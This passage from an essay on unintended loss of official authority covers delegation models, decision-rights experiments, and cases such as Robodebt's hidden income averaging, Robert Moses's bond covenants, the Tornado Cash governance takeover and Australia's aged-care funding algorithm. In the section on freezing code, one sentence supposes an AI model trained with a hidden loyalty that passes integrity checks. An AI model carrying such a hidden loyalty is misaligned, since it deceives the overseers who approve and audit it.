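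Agencies can also lack capacity. *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty, 2004) models governments whose officials carry out policy poorly. In the model, low capacity reduces officials' incentives to comply with legislation, so politicians find it harder to get the actions they want. The politicians then have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or the courts, so the problem persists. This is a theoretical result about whole political systems, but a department that has replaced its experienced staff with automation might face a similar problem on a smaller scale. The minister would need capable clerks to restore manual payments, but hiring them would look like poor value while the department had no manual system for them to run.

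### Deadlines, savings and blame

A deadline can make it sensible to sign without checking at all. Aghion and Tirole model a principal who can start a project now or investigate it first. She loses a month of benefits for every month she delays, but if she finds a better project, she gets the extra benefit for the rest of the project's life. If we ignore interest, she should start at once when a ÷ (1 − a) is at least the rate at which she would learn the truth times the time the project has left.

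Suppose her first month of checking has roughly a 10 per cent chance of settling the matter. If she thinks a is 0.8, she should sign immediately for any project that will last up to 40 months. If she thinks a is 0.3, she should do so only for projects of about four months or less. A benefits system that will run for ten years therefore deserves some checking even if she trusts the department. But a minister who trusts the department just as much, expects to change jobs in two years and counts only the results she will see before she leaves would sign immediately, because the calculation then treats the project as lasting only two years.

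Aghion and Tirole suggest, without modelling it formally, that an agent with a poorly matched project might submit it late to leave the principal less time to investigate. If principals came to expect this, they would have reason to examine late proposals more closely.

Too much work has a similar effect to too little time, and some of the overload may be deliberate. In another version of the model, the best-run organisation always gives its managers more subordinates than they can supervise well. The overload makes the managers' promise not to interfere believable, which encourages subordinates to take initiative. If that is right, good organisations choose to accept some rubber-stamping in return for that initiative. Park also links the appeal of AI tools to overload, since they can sort incoming cases, suggest options, condense long documents and help managers test an argument. These tools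 do lighten the load, but when one regularly proposes actions and gives plausible reasons for them, a busy manager is delegating judgement to it.

Promised savings are easier to count than lost powers. A proposal can include figures for a local office's rent and salaries. The value of an override depends on floods and other events that may never happen, so the proposal may not include a figure for it at all. In the invented department, closing the local offices produced the savings but also removed the clerks who could have kept the payments going. Each closure therefore added to what the department would have to spend to go back.

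Some officials may welcome losing a power because it lets them avoid blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let people punish someone who had chosen an unfair division of money. People punished the person in charge less if that person had left the choice to somebody else, although they understood that this was a way to avoid punishment. Lucas Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011) found a similar effect among third parties who had lost nothing themselves, even when the person in charge had left the intermediary almost no choice. A minister who dislikes cancelling payments might be glad of a machine that does it for her. She would be giving up the power intentionally, so blame avoidance cannot explain why officials give up powers without meaning to. But it does make the unintended cases harder to identify, because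 an official who wanted to escape blame would later give much the same account as one who had made a mistake.

### People who would not give up authority

The best evidence against this account comes from laboratory experiments in which people held on to authority even though it cost them money. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned the Aghion–Tirole model into a card game. The 504 participants were mostly students in Zurich. Each principal and agent saw 36 cards. One was face up and paid both players 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and the other 33 paid nothing.

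The principal began with the right to choose the card, and could either keep that right or transfer it irreversibly to the agent. Both players then paid for a chance to see every card, and paying more improved that chance. The player without the right recommended a card, and the other player chose one.

In two versions of the game the players' interests were close. The principal received 40 points from her own favourite and 35 from the agent's. Every principal should have delegated if both players simply tried to earn as much as they could, but principals delegated only 35.5 per cent of the time in one version and 42.7 per cent in the other. Those who did delegate earned about 30 per cent more in the first version and 45 per cent more in the second. Pessimism about the agents explains little of this, because 68 per cent of the decisions to keep authority in the first version, and 92 per cent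 in the second, were worse than delegating even by the principals' own expectations. Practice didn't remove the reluctance either. Other participants played 50 rounds with a larger reward for delegating, and over the last 25 they delegated only 56.5 per cent of the time.

The same experiment confirmed Aghion and Tirole's account of rubber-stamping. Principals who had kept the right to choose but had not managed to see the cards followed the agent's recommendation 94.1 per cent of the time. Most principals would not give up this formal right, even though those who lacked information almost automatically gave real authority to the agent.

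*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measures this preference in money. Each principal stated the least effort an agent would have to promise before she would let the agent decide. Her answer identified two gambles that she treated as equally good, one in which she decided and one in which the agent did. She later priced both gambles as plain lotteries, with the same odds and payments but no decision to make. Someone who cared only about money would have priced them equally. On average, people valued the lottery that came from delegating about 17 per cent more, so they had been giving up roughly that much to keep the decision for themselves.

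Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, found the preference again in France and Japan and tested whether it came from a wish for independence from other people, for power, or for self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. This may limit how far the experiments apply to ministers, because a student who keeps the right to choose a card is looking after her own earnings, while a minister who overrides a system is deciding about somebody else's payment.

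### Losses that people cannot see

Officials may sign away authority they value because people guard only the powers they can see they are losing. In the card game, each principal had to choose explicitly whether to keep the right or transfer it, whereas the minister's papers presented her decision as one about cost, accuracy and security.

Some evidence on this reply comes from Fehr and colleagues, who compared two versions of the game with similar predicted gains from delegating. In the first, a principal who delegated could still investigate, so she might find her favourite card and then watch the agent choose another. In the second, she could neither investigate nor recommend a card after delegating, so she never learned what she had missed. Principals delegated 41.3 per cent of the time in the first version and 67.1 per cent in the second, even though delegating turned out to be more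 profitable in the first.

Fehr and colleagues think fear of regret is responsible. Principals whom the agent had overruled in one round were less likely to delegate in the next. In a questionnaire after a longer version of the game, principals rated two outcomes that paid the same. The average rating was 5.97 out of 7 when they had not known which card was best for them, and 4.59 when they had known and the agent had ignored it. People who were warier of fair gambles also delegated less often, and Fehr and colleagues use this wariness as a rough measure of aversion to regret.

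Regret can lead someone to keep a power only if they expect to regret losing it. The minister did not know that she was giving up her override, so she had no reason to imagine the Friday when she would need it. In that respect the experiment supports the reply. However, the principals in both versions knew that they were transferring a right, and even those who would never see what they had missed kept it about a third of the time. The payments also differed between the two versions, which makes the comparison less clean.

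A direct test would offer two groups the same contract, with the loss of authority stated on the first page for one group and in a technical annex for the other. If the reply is correct, the second group should sign more often and then object when they try to intervene. None of the experiments on decision rights described above did this, so the reply is plausible but unproven. Officials also sometimes accept a loss they can see. The UK Treasury, for example, deliberately gave up its everyday power over monetary policy.

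Across versions of the card game, principals who had delegated made no effort to learn anything between 37 and 54 per cent of the time, although a small effort cost almost nothing. Officials who discover that they cannot change a system's decisions might likewise stop reading about them, and would then be less able to tell when the system needed changing.

### Thinking that one understands

An official may also fail to look for a missing power because she thinks she already understands the system. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied this kind of overconfidence, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth, in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants rated themselves lower after trying to write out, step by step, how some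 of the devices worked.

They began with 16 graduate students at Yale and found the same pattern among undergraduates, including some at a less selective university. The illusion was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, for procedures and for the plots of films. People seem to know fairly well whether they can name a capital, but they can mistake familiarity with a device's parts and purpose for knowledge of how it works. If the same applies to software, a minister who has watched a smooth demonstration and knows what every screen is for may feel that she understands the system, even if she cannot explain how a third missed appointment leads to a stopped payment.

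Later research extended the idea from devices to public policy. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried to explain how a policy would work became less confident that they understood it and took more moderate positions. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), by Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio, repeated parts of that research with about 1,050 people. These participants also became less confident, but their positions did not become more moderate. If officials respond in the same way, asking a minister to explain a system before she approves it might show her how little she knows without changing her decision. Asking would work better if a gap in her explanation led to a specific demand, such as a demonstration of the override.

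Technical-looking material may make officials more likely to approve what they cannot check. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson showed two research summaries to 200 people online, all with postgraduate degrees. Eriksson added to one summary a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Participants tended to rate the research more highly if its summary contained the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not. This effect differs from automation bias, which affects people who handle a system's output once it is running, because the equation influenced people who were evaluating the work itself.

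One online experiment with short summaries is weak evidence about approval papers. A related earlier study had reported that a trivial chart made a claim about a drug more persuasive, but Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen tried four times to reproduce this in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018) and could not. The charts may have slightly helped people understand the claim. The evidence for an illusion of understanding is stronger than the evidence that equations and charts persuade people by impressing them.

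Unlike students and online volunteers, officials have advisers, can send a paper back with questions, and may have seen earlier projects fail. They have also sought or accepted positions of authority, so they may value authority more than a student does, in which case the card game underestimates their resistance to giving it up. Yet experience in office does not seem to prevent ordinary errors of judgement. Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel for *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018). The politicians were at least as prone as other citizens to several common errors, and more likely to continue a failing course of action because of what they had already spent on it.

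Sheffer and colleagues did not test how well politicians think they understand technical systems, or what they would give up to keep a power. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to what might go wrong than to how often it does. The 42.7 per cent figure, for example, comes from students choosing cards for small sums, so it is a poor basis for predicting how many ministers would sign away an override.

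## Proposals whose papers hide what the design does

If people mainly protect the powers they can see they are losing, much depends on what an official reads before she signs. A summary may leave out how the system works, as happened with an Australian welfare scheme. A complete legal text may contain a power that few readers notice, as happened with a New York bridge authority. Even an accurate text gives no protection if somebody can replace it after the vote, as happened with a cryptocurrency service. A safeguard that suits one of these problems does little for the others.

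### Robodebt and the averaging error

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, describes the method. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the earnings people had declared each fortnight with their yearly income in tax office records. If the two did not match, the department invited the person to explain. If the person did not reply, a computer spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and treated any excess over the declared amount as hidden earnings.

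The law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, so averaging gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights, loses her job, then claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully declares no earnings.

| Each fortnight | While working (13) | While on benefits (13) |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
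| What averaging assumes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | Not relevant | $1,000 |

The computer calculates $13,000 of undeclared income that never existed. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the resulting debt would be $5,850, although she owes nothing. The yearly total is correct, so checking it against the tax record would not reveal the mistake. Averaging can also hide a real debt. If she had claimed benefits during the 13 fortnights when she was working and declared nothing, the computer would have detected only half of her undeclared income.

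Human Services wanted automatic averaging because it had far more mismatches than its staff could investigate. They could investigate about 30,000 cases a year by hand, so the backlog of 866,857 from three tax years would have taken almost 29 years to clear. The department hoped to recover $1.2 billion. Averaging was the core of the proposal because without it the department could not have handled that many cases or achieved those savings.

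### From the minister's brief to the cabinet paper

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law and policy, and its staff objected early. In November 2014 a policy officer wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and that the government could not defend such debts before a tribunal. In December a lawyer there gave cautious formal advice that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

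Human Services was less eager to have the question examined. When a colleague sent Social Services an early analysis of the backlog, Mark Withnell, the general manager in charge, complained that "now we have given away control of it!" In January 2015 Human Services' lawyers answered three questions about the proposal, but nobody had asked them whether averaging was lawful. An official then drafted a request for advice on that point, but her manager told her to hold it because he thought the department was "very safe" on the policy advice it already had.

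On 12 February 2015 Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at Human Services, signed a brief to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services. Earlier drafts had described an "income smoothing methodology", but later ones no longer named it. The brief said Social Services had advised that new legislation would be necessary. It also said that the work could go ahead under existing arrangements, and that changes to policy and law would strengthen it. On 20 February Morrison agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and keep working on the legislative changes.

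Golightly then told Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, that Morrison wanted to avoid legislation. Morrison later denied this, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted his denial. Wilson replied that without new legislation the government had to keep calculating income as before. The next morning, 27 February, Withnell told two of Wilson's colleagues that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He then had his staff edit the draft. They removed a sentence explaining that the system would spread income equally over the period of employment, and replaced it with an assurance that nothing about the calculation would change. They also recorded on the checklist at the end that the proposal needed no legislation. The system and the savings estimate stayed the same.

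| Document, 2015 | How it describes the method | Whether it needs legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Draft brief, 15 January | "Income smoothing" | Possibly |
| Brief to Morrison, 12 February | Use of tax data, with no mention of averaging | Yes, according to Social Services |
| Cabinet proposal, 25 March | "Will not change how income is assessed" | No |

Some officials at Social Services still had doubts. On 4 March their lawyers advised that at least some parts of the wider package would need legislation, and they asked Human Services to note this in the paper. One email about this request took three days to arrive, and another seems never to have reached the person it was meant for. A manager at Human Services acknowledged a third, but nobody changed the paper.

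Advice on a different question may have added to the confusion. On 6 March the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service, advised that no legislation was necessary to authorise the *spending*. That advice did not settle whether the department could lawfully calculate debts by averaging.

The cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the proposal on 25 March. It was one of 51 from the social services portfolio, and officials had already had to cut it to three pages and a checklist. In the weeks before the budget, the committee met for four to six hours at a time, so even a six-hour meeting on this portfolio alone would have allowed about seven minutes for each proposal. Morrison told investigators that ministers concentrated on a finance department summary, known as a "Green", although the full submissions were available. Reading the full submission would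 not have helped them much, because it contained the false assurance.

The ministers could have evaluated the design if their papers had included a page explaining it. The technology was not difficult, since the example of the woman with 13 fortnights of work needs only division and subtraction.

Cabinet kept all its legal powers. It could have amended or cancelled the scheme at any time, and the department did pause it in January 2017. In March 2015, cabinet lost the chance to make an informed choice between changing the law, paying for many more manual checks, and dropping the idea. That loss was serious, but it differs from the invented minister's. She knew what she wanted done and had no way to do it, whereas cabinet could intervene but had no reason to think it should. Robodebt is therefore not a case of self-displacement in the strict sense. Benefit recipients lost more than ministers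 did, since they had to disprove debts that might be several years old. The department also disregarded Parliament's rule that income counts in the fortnight when a person earns it.

There is no sign that the committee as a whole meant to approve an unlawful method. Two inquiries reached different conclusions about what particular people knew.

### What the inquiries found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, delivered its report in July 2023. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the new anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate. An inspector then found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy took over the matter. The deputy's report, published in March 2026, presents the earlier findings and its own.

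| Person and post | Royal Commission | Anti-corruption commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Deliberately misled the cabinet committee | Corrupt conduct: misled Social Services |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading the committee | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Knew the plan used averaging and had received a warning that this was contrary to the law | No corrupt conduct |
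| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly acted to mislead the Ombudsman, or with that effect, in 2017 | Corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Knowingly acted to mislead the Ombudsman, or with that effect, in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legal basis in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |

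The National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that Withnell meant to mislead cabinet. Two of his staff believed that existing law allowed averaging when a person did not reply, because caseworkers had long used it as a last resort after a full investigation. By late February they may have persuaded him. If so, he deceived Social Services about the method while believing it was legal. The commission referred nobody for prosecution, since much of its evidence is inadmissible in a criminal court. It was also deciding only whether conduct was corrupt, not whether people had done their jobs properly, so a finding of no corrupt conduct does not show that anyone checked the proposal carefully.

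Withnell first told the Royal Commission that his department had abandoned averaging, but later told the anti-corruption investigators that staff would have used it only after a full manual investigation. His lawyers argued that there was too little evidence of what he had said on 27 February, that he had not misled Social Services, and that he had acted on Golightly's instructions. The deputy commissioner rejected all of this, partly because the savings depended on automatic averaging. Golightly had died before either inquiry began, so she could not give her side.

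Morrison publicly rejected the Royal Commission's findings against him as wrong and unsubstantiated. He had told the Commission that officials described averaging to him as an established practice, but it did not believe him. Campbell said she could not recall Golightly telling her that Social Services had dropped its demand for legislation. Wilson said she had believed in 2015 that the measure did not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission supports her on this point, because it found that Withnell's edits misled her.

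The missing page explains the scheme's approval better than it explains how long the scheme lasted. Officials had defended averaging as a last resort for people who did not reply, but in a trial in 2015, 60 per cent did not reply, so averaging was the usual result. Staff put that figure in a draft brief for Campbell, which Golightly decided not to send. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who had received misleading answers, reported that the scheme complied with the law. It continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised otherwise in September 2019. About four in five reviews began after the start of 2017, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). By then newspapers and academics were publicly criticising averaging, so ministers could learn of it without a cabinet paper.

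### Disclosure statements and attached legal advice

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made three recommendations about what cabinet papers should contain. Recommendation 15.1 would require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, separately from whether it needs one to authorise spending. Under 15.2, departments would attach any legal advice on that question to the versions they circulate to ministers and other agencies. Under 15.3, they would state whether the Australian Government Solicitor had reviewed the advice and agreed with it.

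In 2015 the separate statement would have stopped anyone from treating the spending advice as an answer about debts. Attaching the advice that Social Services' lawyers had written in December would probably have helped more, because Human Services controlled the wording of the proposal but not of that advice. A reader in another department could have compared the lawyers' sentence with "will not change how income is assessed" and asked which was right.

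The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists all three recommendations as implemented, but the government accepted recommendation 15.2 only in principle, because it thought short summaries would help ministers more than complete legal advice. That is reasonable for a committee with seven minutes per proposal, but writing a summary gives someone another chance to leave out the awkward sentence. Ministers could receive the summary while other departments received the full advice, so that someone with time to read both could compare them.

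Disclosure rules cover only advice that exists, and Robodebt shows why this is a weakness. The manager at Human Services held back the question about averaging, so there was no answer to attach. The government's version of 15.1 partly addresses this by requiring departments to say when they have been unable to determine whether a proposal needs legislation. But an official who feels "very safe" would probably not think the requirement applied to him.

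Lawyers can also give sound advice about a different system from the one being built. In the week before the cabinet meeting, Social Services prepared a checklist of the laws that the package might require. By then, some of its officials believed that averaging had been dropped, and the checklist did not indicate that income matching needed any legislation. A manager at Human Services took this as agreement that it needed none. If officials had attached the checklist to the cabinet paper, it would have reassured ministers about a scheme without averaging, which nobody was building.

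The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations, because it thought the reforms already in place should be enough to prevent a repetition. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had been more cautious in 2023, writing that the recommendations could not prevent another Robodebt by themselves. The cautious view fits the evidence better. The new rules would attach a department's legal advice, but Withnell gave his false assurance to that same department. A new box on a form also would not have changed the conditions the commission described, in which he was exhausted and worked for a manager whose staff were afraid to bring her bad news.

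Ministers could require any proposal that changes a calculation to include a worked example, showing one ordinary person's figures under the old and new methods. This would be harder to fake than a statement. Withnell's staff would have had to show the woman's $1,000 a fortnight or invent a calculation that the programmers could recognise as false. Outsiders would still find these examples hard to check, because the government declined to follow Holmes's suggestion to end the special secrecy of cabinet documents.

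### Robert Moses and the Triborough authority

Full disclosure of the text would not have helped with Robert Moses, because any legislator could already read his methods in the bills. Moses built parks, bridges and expressways in New York for about four decades without winning an election. In the biography *The Power Broker* (1974), the journalist Robert Caro attributes much of this to Moses's skill in drafting laws. *Power and Democracy in Urban Planning* (Friedman, 2015) summarises Caro's account and disputes parts of it.

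Moses worked mainly through public authorities, government bodies that could borrow money like companies, take land by compulsory purchase, and keep their records private. Before Moses, an authority normally built one project, repaid its lenders from the tolls, and closed. Moses noticed that the bridges were earning much more than expected. If an authority borrowed against the surplus to fund new projects, it would always have debts and never have to close.

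The statutes also needed to allow those new projects. The bills let authorities build "connecting" roads and works that helped people use the original project. Caro argues that in practice these phrases let Moses build almost any public facility almost anywhere, though they look routine because a bridge is useless without a road leading to it.

The bonds gave the most durable protection. A bond covenant is a promise to the people who buy the bonds, for example about how the authority will use its tolls. The legislature could amend its own statute at any time, but the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. Once investors had bought bonds on the strength of the statute, undoing the promises risked a lawsuit. In the 1960s Mayor John Lindsay's administration planned to use the authority's tolls to support the subway, but Caro remarks that none of its lawyers seemed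 to have heard of bond covenants.

The surviving statute supports part of Caro's account. The New York State Senate's *§ 552-a. Consolidation* (2014) merges several authorities into the Triborough Bridge and Tunnel Authority, gives all the merged body's powers to its board, and preserves the bondholders' right to enforce their contracts. Its last subdivision first bars the authority from using one predecessor's tolls to pay the other's existing bonds. The same sentence ends by providing that this does not limit the use of "tolls or revenues from any project" to pay for bonds authorised after the merger. Tolls from a profitable bridge could therefore support borrowing for a different project. A legislator who read only the first half of the sentence would have seen a limit on Moses but not this permission. The section does not mention connecting roads or how long the authority would last,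 so it neither confirms nor refutes Caro on those points.

Moses lost control in 1968, when Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged Triborough into a regional transport agency. The bondholders threatened a lawsuit that Caro thinks they could have won. The governor's brother David ran Chase, the trustee for the bonds, and the challenge ended. Caro concludes that removing Moses took an unusually independent governor whose brother ran that bank. Caro's view of the lawsuit is plausible because the US Supreme Court later stopped New Jersey from repealing a covenant that restricted another authority's spending on railways, in *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977).

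### Moses's reply and the historians

In August 1974 Moses answered Caro in a long typed statement, complaining of mistakes and unsupported charges. He defended the removal of residents as unavoidable for a builder of his kind. That defense does not address how he drafted the statutes, whether or not it excuses the expressways. Friedman thought the reply was so haughty that it confirmed Caro's portrait of Moses.

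Historians have been kinder to Moses than Caro was. In 2007 Kenneth Jackson argued that Caro had exaggerated Moses's influence, and that what Moses built had helped New York recover later. Friedman does not give Moses credit for the recovery but agrees that Caro makes one man too important. Other American cities drove expressways through poor districts without anyone like Moses, and New York's regional planners had proposed similar networks. On this view, Moses stayed in power because the banks liked the bonds, the building unions liked the jobs and the public liked the parks.

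These objections are mainly about who deserves the blame for the roads, and they do not refute the account of the covenants. But they weaken the claim that legislators were fooled. If influential groups wanted a rich and independent authority, some of the legislators who voted for it may have understood what they were creating.

A competent lawyer with enough time could have evaluated the design. The legislators lost a power of their own, because they could no longer freely redirect the authority's money after it had sold the bonds. The later mayors did not displace themselves, because they inherited that arrangement. Whether the legislators' loss was unintended depends on how far one trusts Caro, and it probably varied among members. If he is right about most of them, the case comes closer to self-displacement than Robodebt does. The British clause on the Bank of England named the power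 that the Treasury was giving up, while the Triborough section grants powers to a board, and readers have to work out what everyone else has lost.

### Reading the operative text

The remedy in this case is to have someone independent of the drafter read the operative text (the words that have legal effect) instead of the explanatory note. A reader told only to check the bill would probably list unclear phrases. It would be more useful to ask the reader what the legislature can do today that it could not do after the bill had passed and the authority had sold its bonds.

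The second half of that question matters because the loss came from a combination of documents. The statute allowed the borrowing, the bond contract contained the promises, and the Constitution protected them. Someone who read only the bill might have reported, correctly, that the legislature could repeal it at any time. The reader therefore also needs the draft contracts, which may not exist when the legislature votes. In that case, the legislature could require the authority to submit the covenants for approval before selling any bonds.

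Independent reading would also fail if nobody wanted to know what it found. A legislative lawyer who warned in the 1930s that Moses was becoming hard to remove would have been warning members whose districts were waiting for parks. The warning would still have been worth giving, because a member who voted for the bill anyway could not later claim not to have known.

### The Tornado Cash vote

In May 2023, the users of Tornado Cash approved a proposal whose text later changed, which made reading it beforehand an unreliable check. Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's deposits so that outsiders cannot easily tell who has paid whom. Holders of its token, TORN, could lock their tokens and vote on changes to the service. Each proposal was a computer program. If it passed, the governance system would run the program with authority over the voting system itself,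 and no official could step in to refuse.

An attacker submitted a proposal and described it as using the same logic as an earlier one that voters had accepted. The new proposal also contained an extra feature that let the attacker delete its program. After the vote passed, the attacker deleted the program and put a different one at the same blockchain address. The governance system had recorded the address but not the program's contents, so on 20 May it ran the replacement, which gave the attacker 1.2 million votes.

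Reports differ on the number of legitimate votes. The usual figure, about 700,000, comes from a security researcher known as samczsun, who publicised the attack. It is the total held by genuine token holders at the time, although some reports presented it as the number cast on the proposal. On that figure, the attacker held 1.2 million of 1.9 million votes, or 63 per cent. If the true number was lower, the attacker's majority was larger.

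With that majority, the attacker could pass any proposal and withdraw tokens that other people had locked, and did take and sell some of them. The attacker could not take the deposits in the main mixing pools, because the developers had earlier given up their own ability to change that code. Within about a day, the attacker proposed cancelling the false votes, which the token holders could not have forced through themselves. They approved the proposal and had control again by late May. Nobody has established why the attacker chose to give it back.

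Token holders could have evaluated part of the design. An expert who compared the program with the earlier proposal would have found the extra feature and might have asked why a routine change needed to delete itself. But nobody could have read the replacement during the vote, because it was not yet in place. The voters lost their own power, and they plainly did not mean to give it away. Of the three cases, this one best fits the definition of unintended self-displacement. Somebody set out to deceive these voters, whereas the invented minister's suppliers and staff had no plan to deceive her.

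### Delay between approval and effect

A common safeguard against such surprises is a waiting period between the vote and when the decision takes effect. This gives people time to read the proposal and warn others of any problems, even if they missed the vote. Tornado Cash had a short waiting period, but it did not help because the attacker could still change the program before the system ran it.

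Delay therefore needs a second rule that freezes the program's code. When voting opens, the governance system could record the program's digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. It could then refuse to run any program that doesn't match. In March 2024 Ethereum's developers restricted the deletion feature that the attacker had used, but programmers have other ways to make code replaceable. For instance, a program can fetch its instructions from a second program, so the fingerprint has to cover both.

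The same problem can arise when a department buys software. It may test and approve one version and then receive automatic updates, any of which could remove an override that the approved version had. The contract would need to treat such an update as a new proposal. Freezing a proposal's text does not fix a flaw that was there from the beginning. An AI model trained with a hidden loyalty, for example, could still match its fingerprint.

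Waiting also does harm when the change is urgent. If a thief is using a fault to drain money from a service, a delay of several days lets the theft continue. Designers often add an emergency route that skips the wait, but this gives attackers and impatient officials a reason to call everything an emergency. The emergency route is safer if it can only stop things, so that anyone who wants to add a power still has to wait.

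The timing of a pause also matters. For Triborough, a pause needed to come after the statute passed but before the first sale of bonds under it, while legislators could still amend the law without breaking a promise to anyone.

Robodebt had a much longer delay than any of these proposals would require. More than a year passed between cabinet's approval in March 2015 and the automated system's due date. A trial during that time showed that most people did not reply to the letters. Ministers needed this evidence, but no rule required anyone to send it to them. A waiting period should therefore end with a report to the people who approved the proposal, written by someone other than its sponsor, and a second decision on whether to go ahead.

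## Removing the human override in Australian aged care and disability support

Since 1 November 2025, the people who assess older Australians for home care have had no authority to change the funding level that a computer calculates. Legislators could read the rule that removed this authority, as they could read Robert Moses's statutes, but the department that wrote the rule was still working out its effect less than two weeks before it applied.

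### From an interview to a funding class

Support at Home is the Australian government's programme of subsidised care for older people living in their own homes. To join, a person talks to a trained assessor, who fills in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The questions cover health, mobility and circumstances, and the assessor adds whichever of 11 established clinical tests apply, such as a depression scale. Assessments can take three hours for people with complex needs, and assessors do about 24 per cent of all assessments by phone, according to *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's report on a Senate hearing.

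An algorithm then uses the answers to assign the person to one of eight funding classes. The health department's internal papers, released under freedom of information law as *Dot points on override* (Blackwood, 2026), describe three layers in the calculation. The first covers what the person can do, and the second how well the help they already have meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make the person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but do not include the regression equations that give each factor in the third a statistical weight. A separate algorithm determines how urgently the person needs a place.

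The lowest funding class is worth $10,731 a year and the highest $78,106, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* in the Hindustan Times. Someone placed one class too low could lose between $5,300 and $20,000 a year. Assessors can write free-text notes and use them to prepare the person's support plan, but the algorithm does not use them. If an assessor notes that a client's daughter is about to move overseas, and none of the standard questions covers this, the note cannot affect the client's funding.

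By law, a person still makes the decision. An official called an assessment delegate approves access to care under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and decides the funding class under section 78. The delegate must follow the criteria in the Rules, and the department interprets section 81-10 of the Rules as allowing only the class the algorithm produces. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, told senators that the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

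The software still has an override function, which prompts the assessor for a reason. Assessors may use it to recommend short-term care, such as the end-of-life pathway, or a move to residential care, but not to raise someone from class 3 to class 4. An assessor who thinks class 3 is too little for a client to manage at home can therefore recommend a nursing home but not the next class of home care.

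These delegates have an override control on the screen, but the law does not let them use it for home care classes, so restoring their override would depend mainly on changing the law. The invented minister had the opposite problem, with a legal right to continue payments but no control on the screen for doing so.

### How the override disappeared

Work on the tool began in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people and could override its results. A three-month national trial that began in April 2023 collected 22,002 assessments.

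The department then hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to review the trial data. In its report, which is among the released papers, Taylor Fry treated the option of keeping a human in charge of the final funding decision as an important limit on its opinion. Whether the system would work "sufficiently well to remove the role of a human decision-maker" was outside the review's scope. The consultants expected substantial testing before the department settled that question, and thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before using it to determine anyone's funding. They also found the data sparse in places, with fewer than 3 per cent of participants having completed the incontinence and depression scales, probably because few met the criteria for taking them.

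The department later defended the algorithm by pointing to those 22,000 assessments. They may be a good basis for estimating what people need, but the department had not asked the independent reviewers whether the results were reliable enough to use without an override.

Lauren Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance said assessors would have an override. On 14 October 2025 Rachel Blackwood, who ran the branch responsible for assessments, sent her superior, Greg Pugh, a list of points on the subject, including that delegates had to decide classes by the methods in the Rules. On the evening of Sunday 19 October and the following morning, her colleagues were still exchanging example cases and comments on draft instructions, which one of them thought "still run into the authority issue". The department withheld much of this exchange, some of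 it as privileged legal advice.

On 31 October, the day before the new system started, the department planned to release a revised manual that limited the override. Its talking points for calls to assessment organisations said the change rested on "clear legal guidance". The department also prepared a reply to a question that stated, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asked how anyone would know the algorithm was right. The suggested reply mentioned the 22,000 assessments, the assessors' role in supplying the answers, and regular monitoring. The department also planned to monitor overrides as part of managing its contracts with assessment organisations, though it promised to be supportive while people adjusted. This monitoring would have given organisations that wanted to keep their contracts a reason to discourage staff from using the override.

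### What ministers knew

Pugh told the Senate hearing that the government had decided, during its normal deliberations on the 2024–25 budget, to use an algorithm. He could not say when officials had first briefed the government on using one, and promised a written answer. Asked who had removed the override, he said the decision was "made by government". The Medical Republic dates the removal to the run-up to the same budget, but the answer it quotes about timing was about the decision to use an algorithm.

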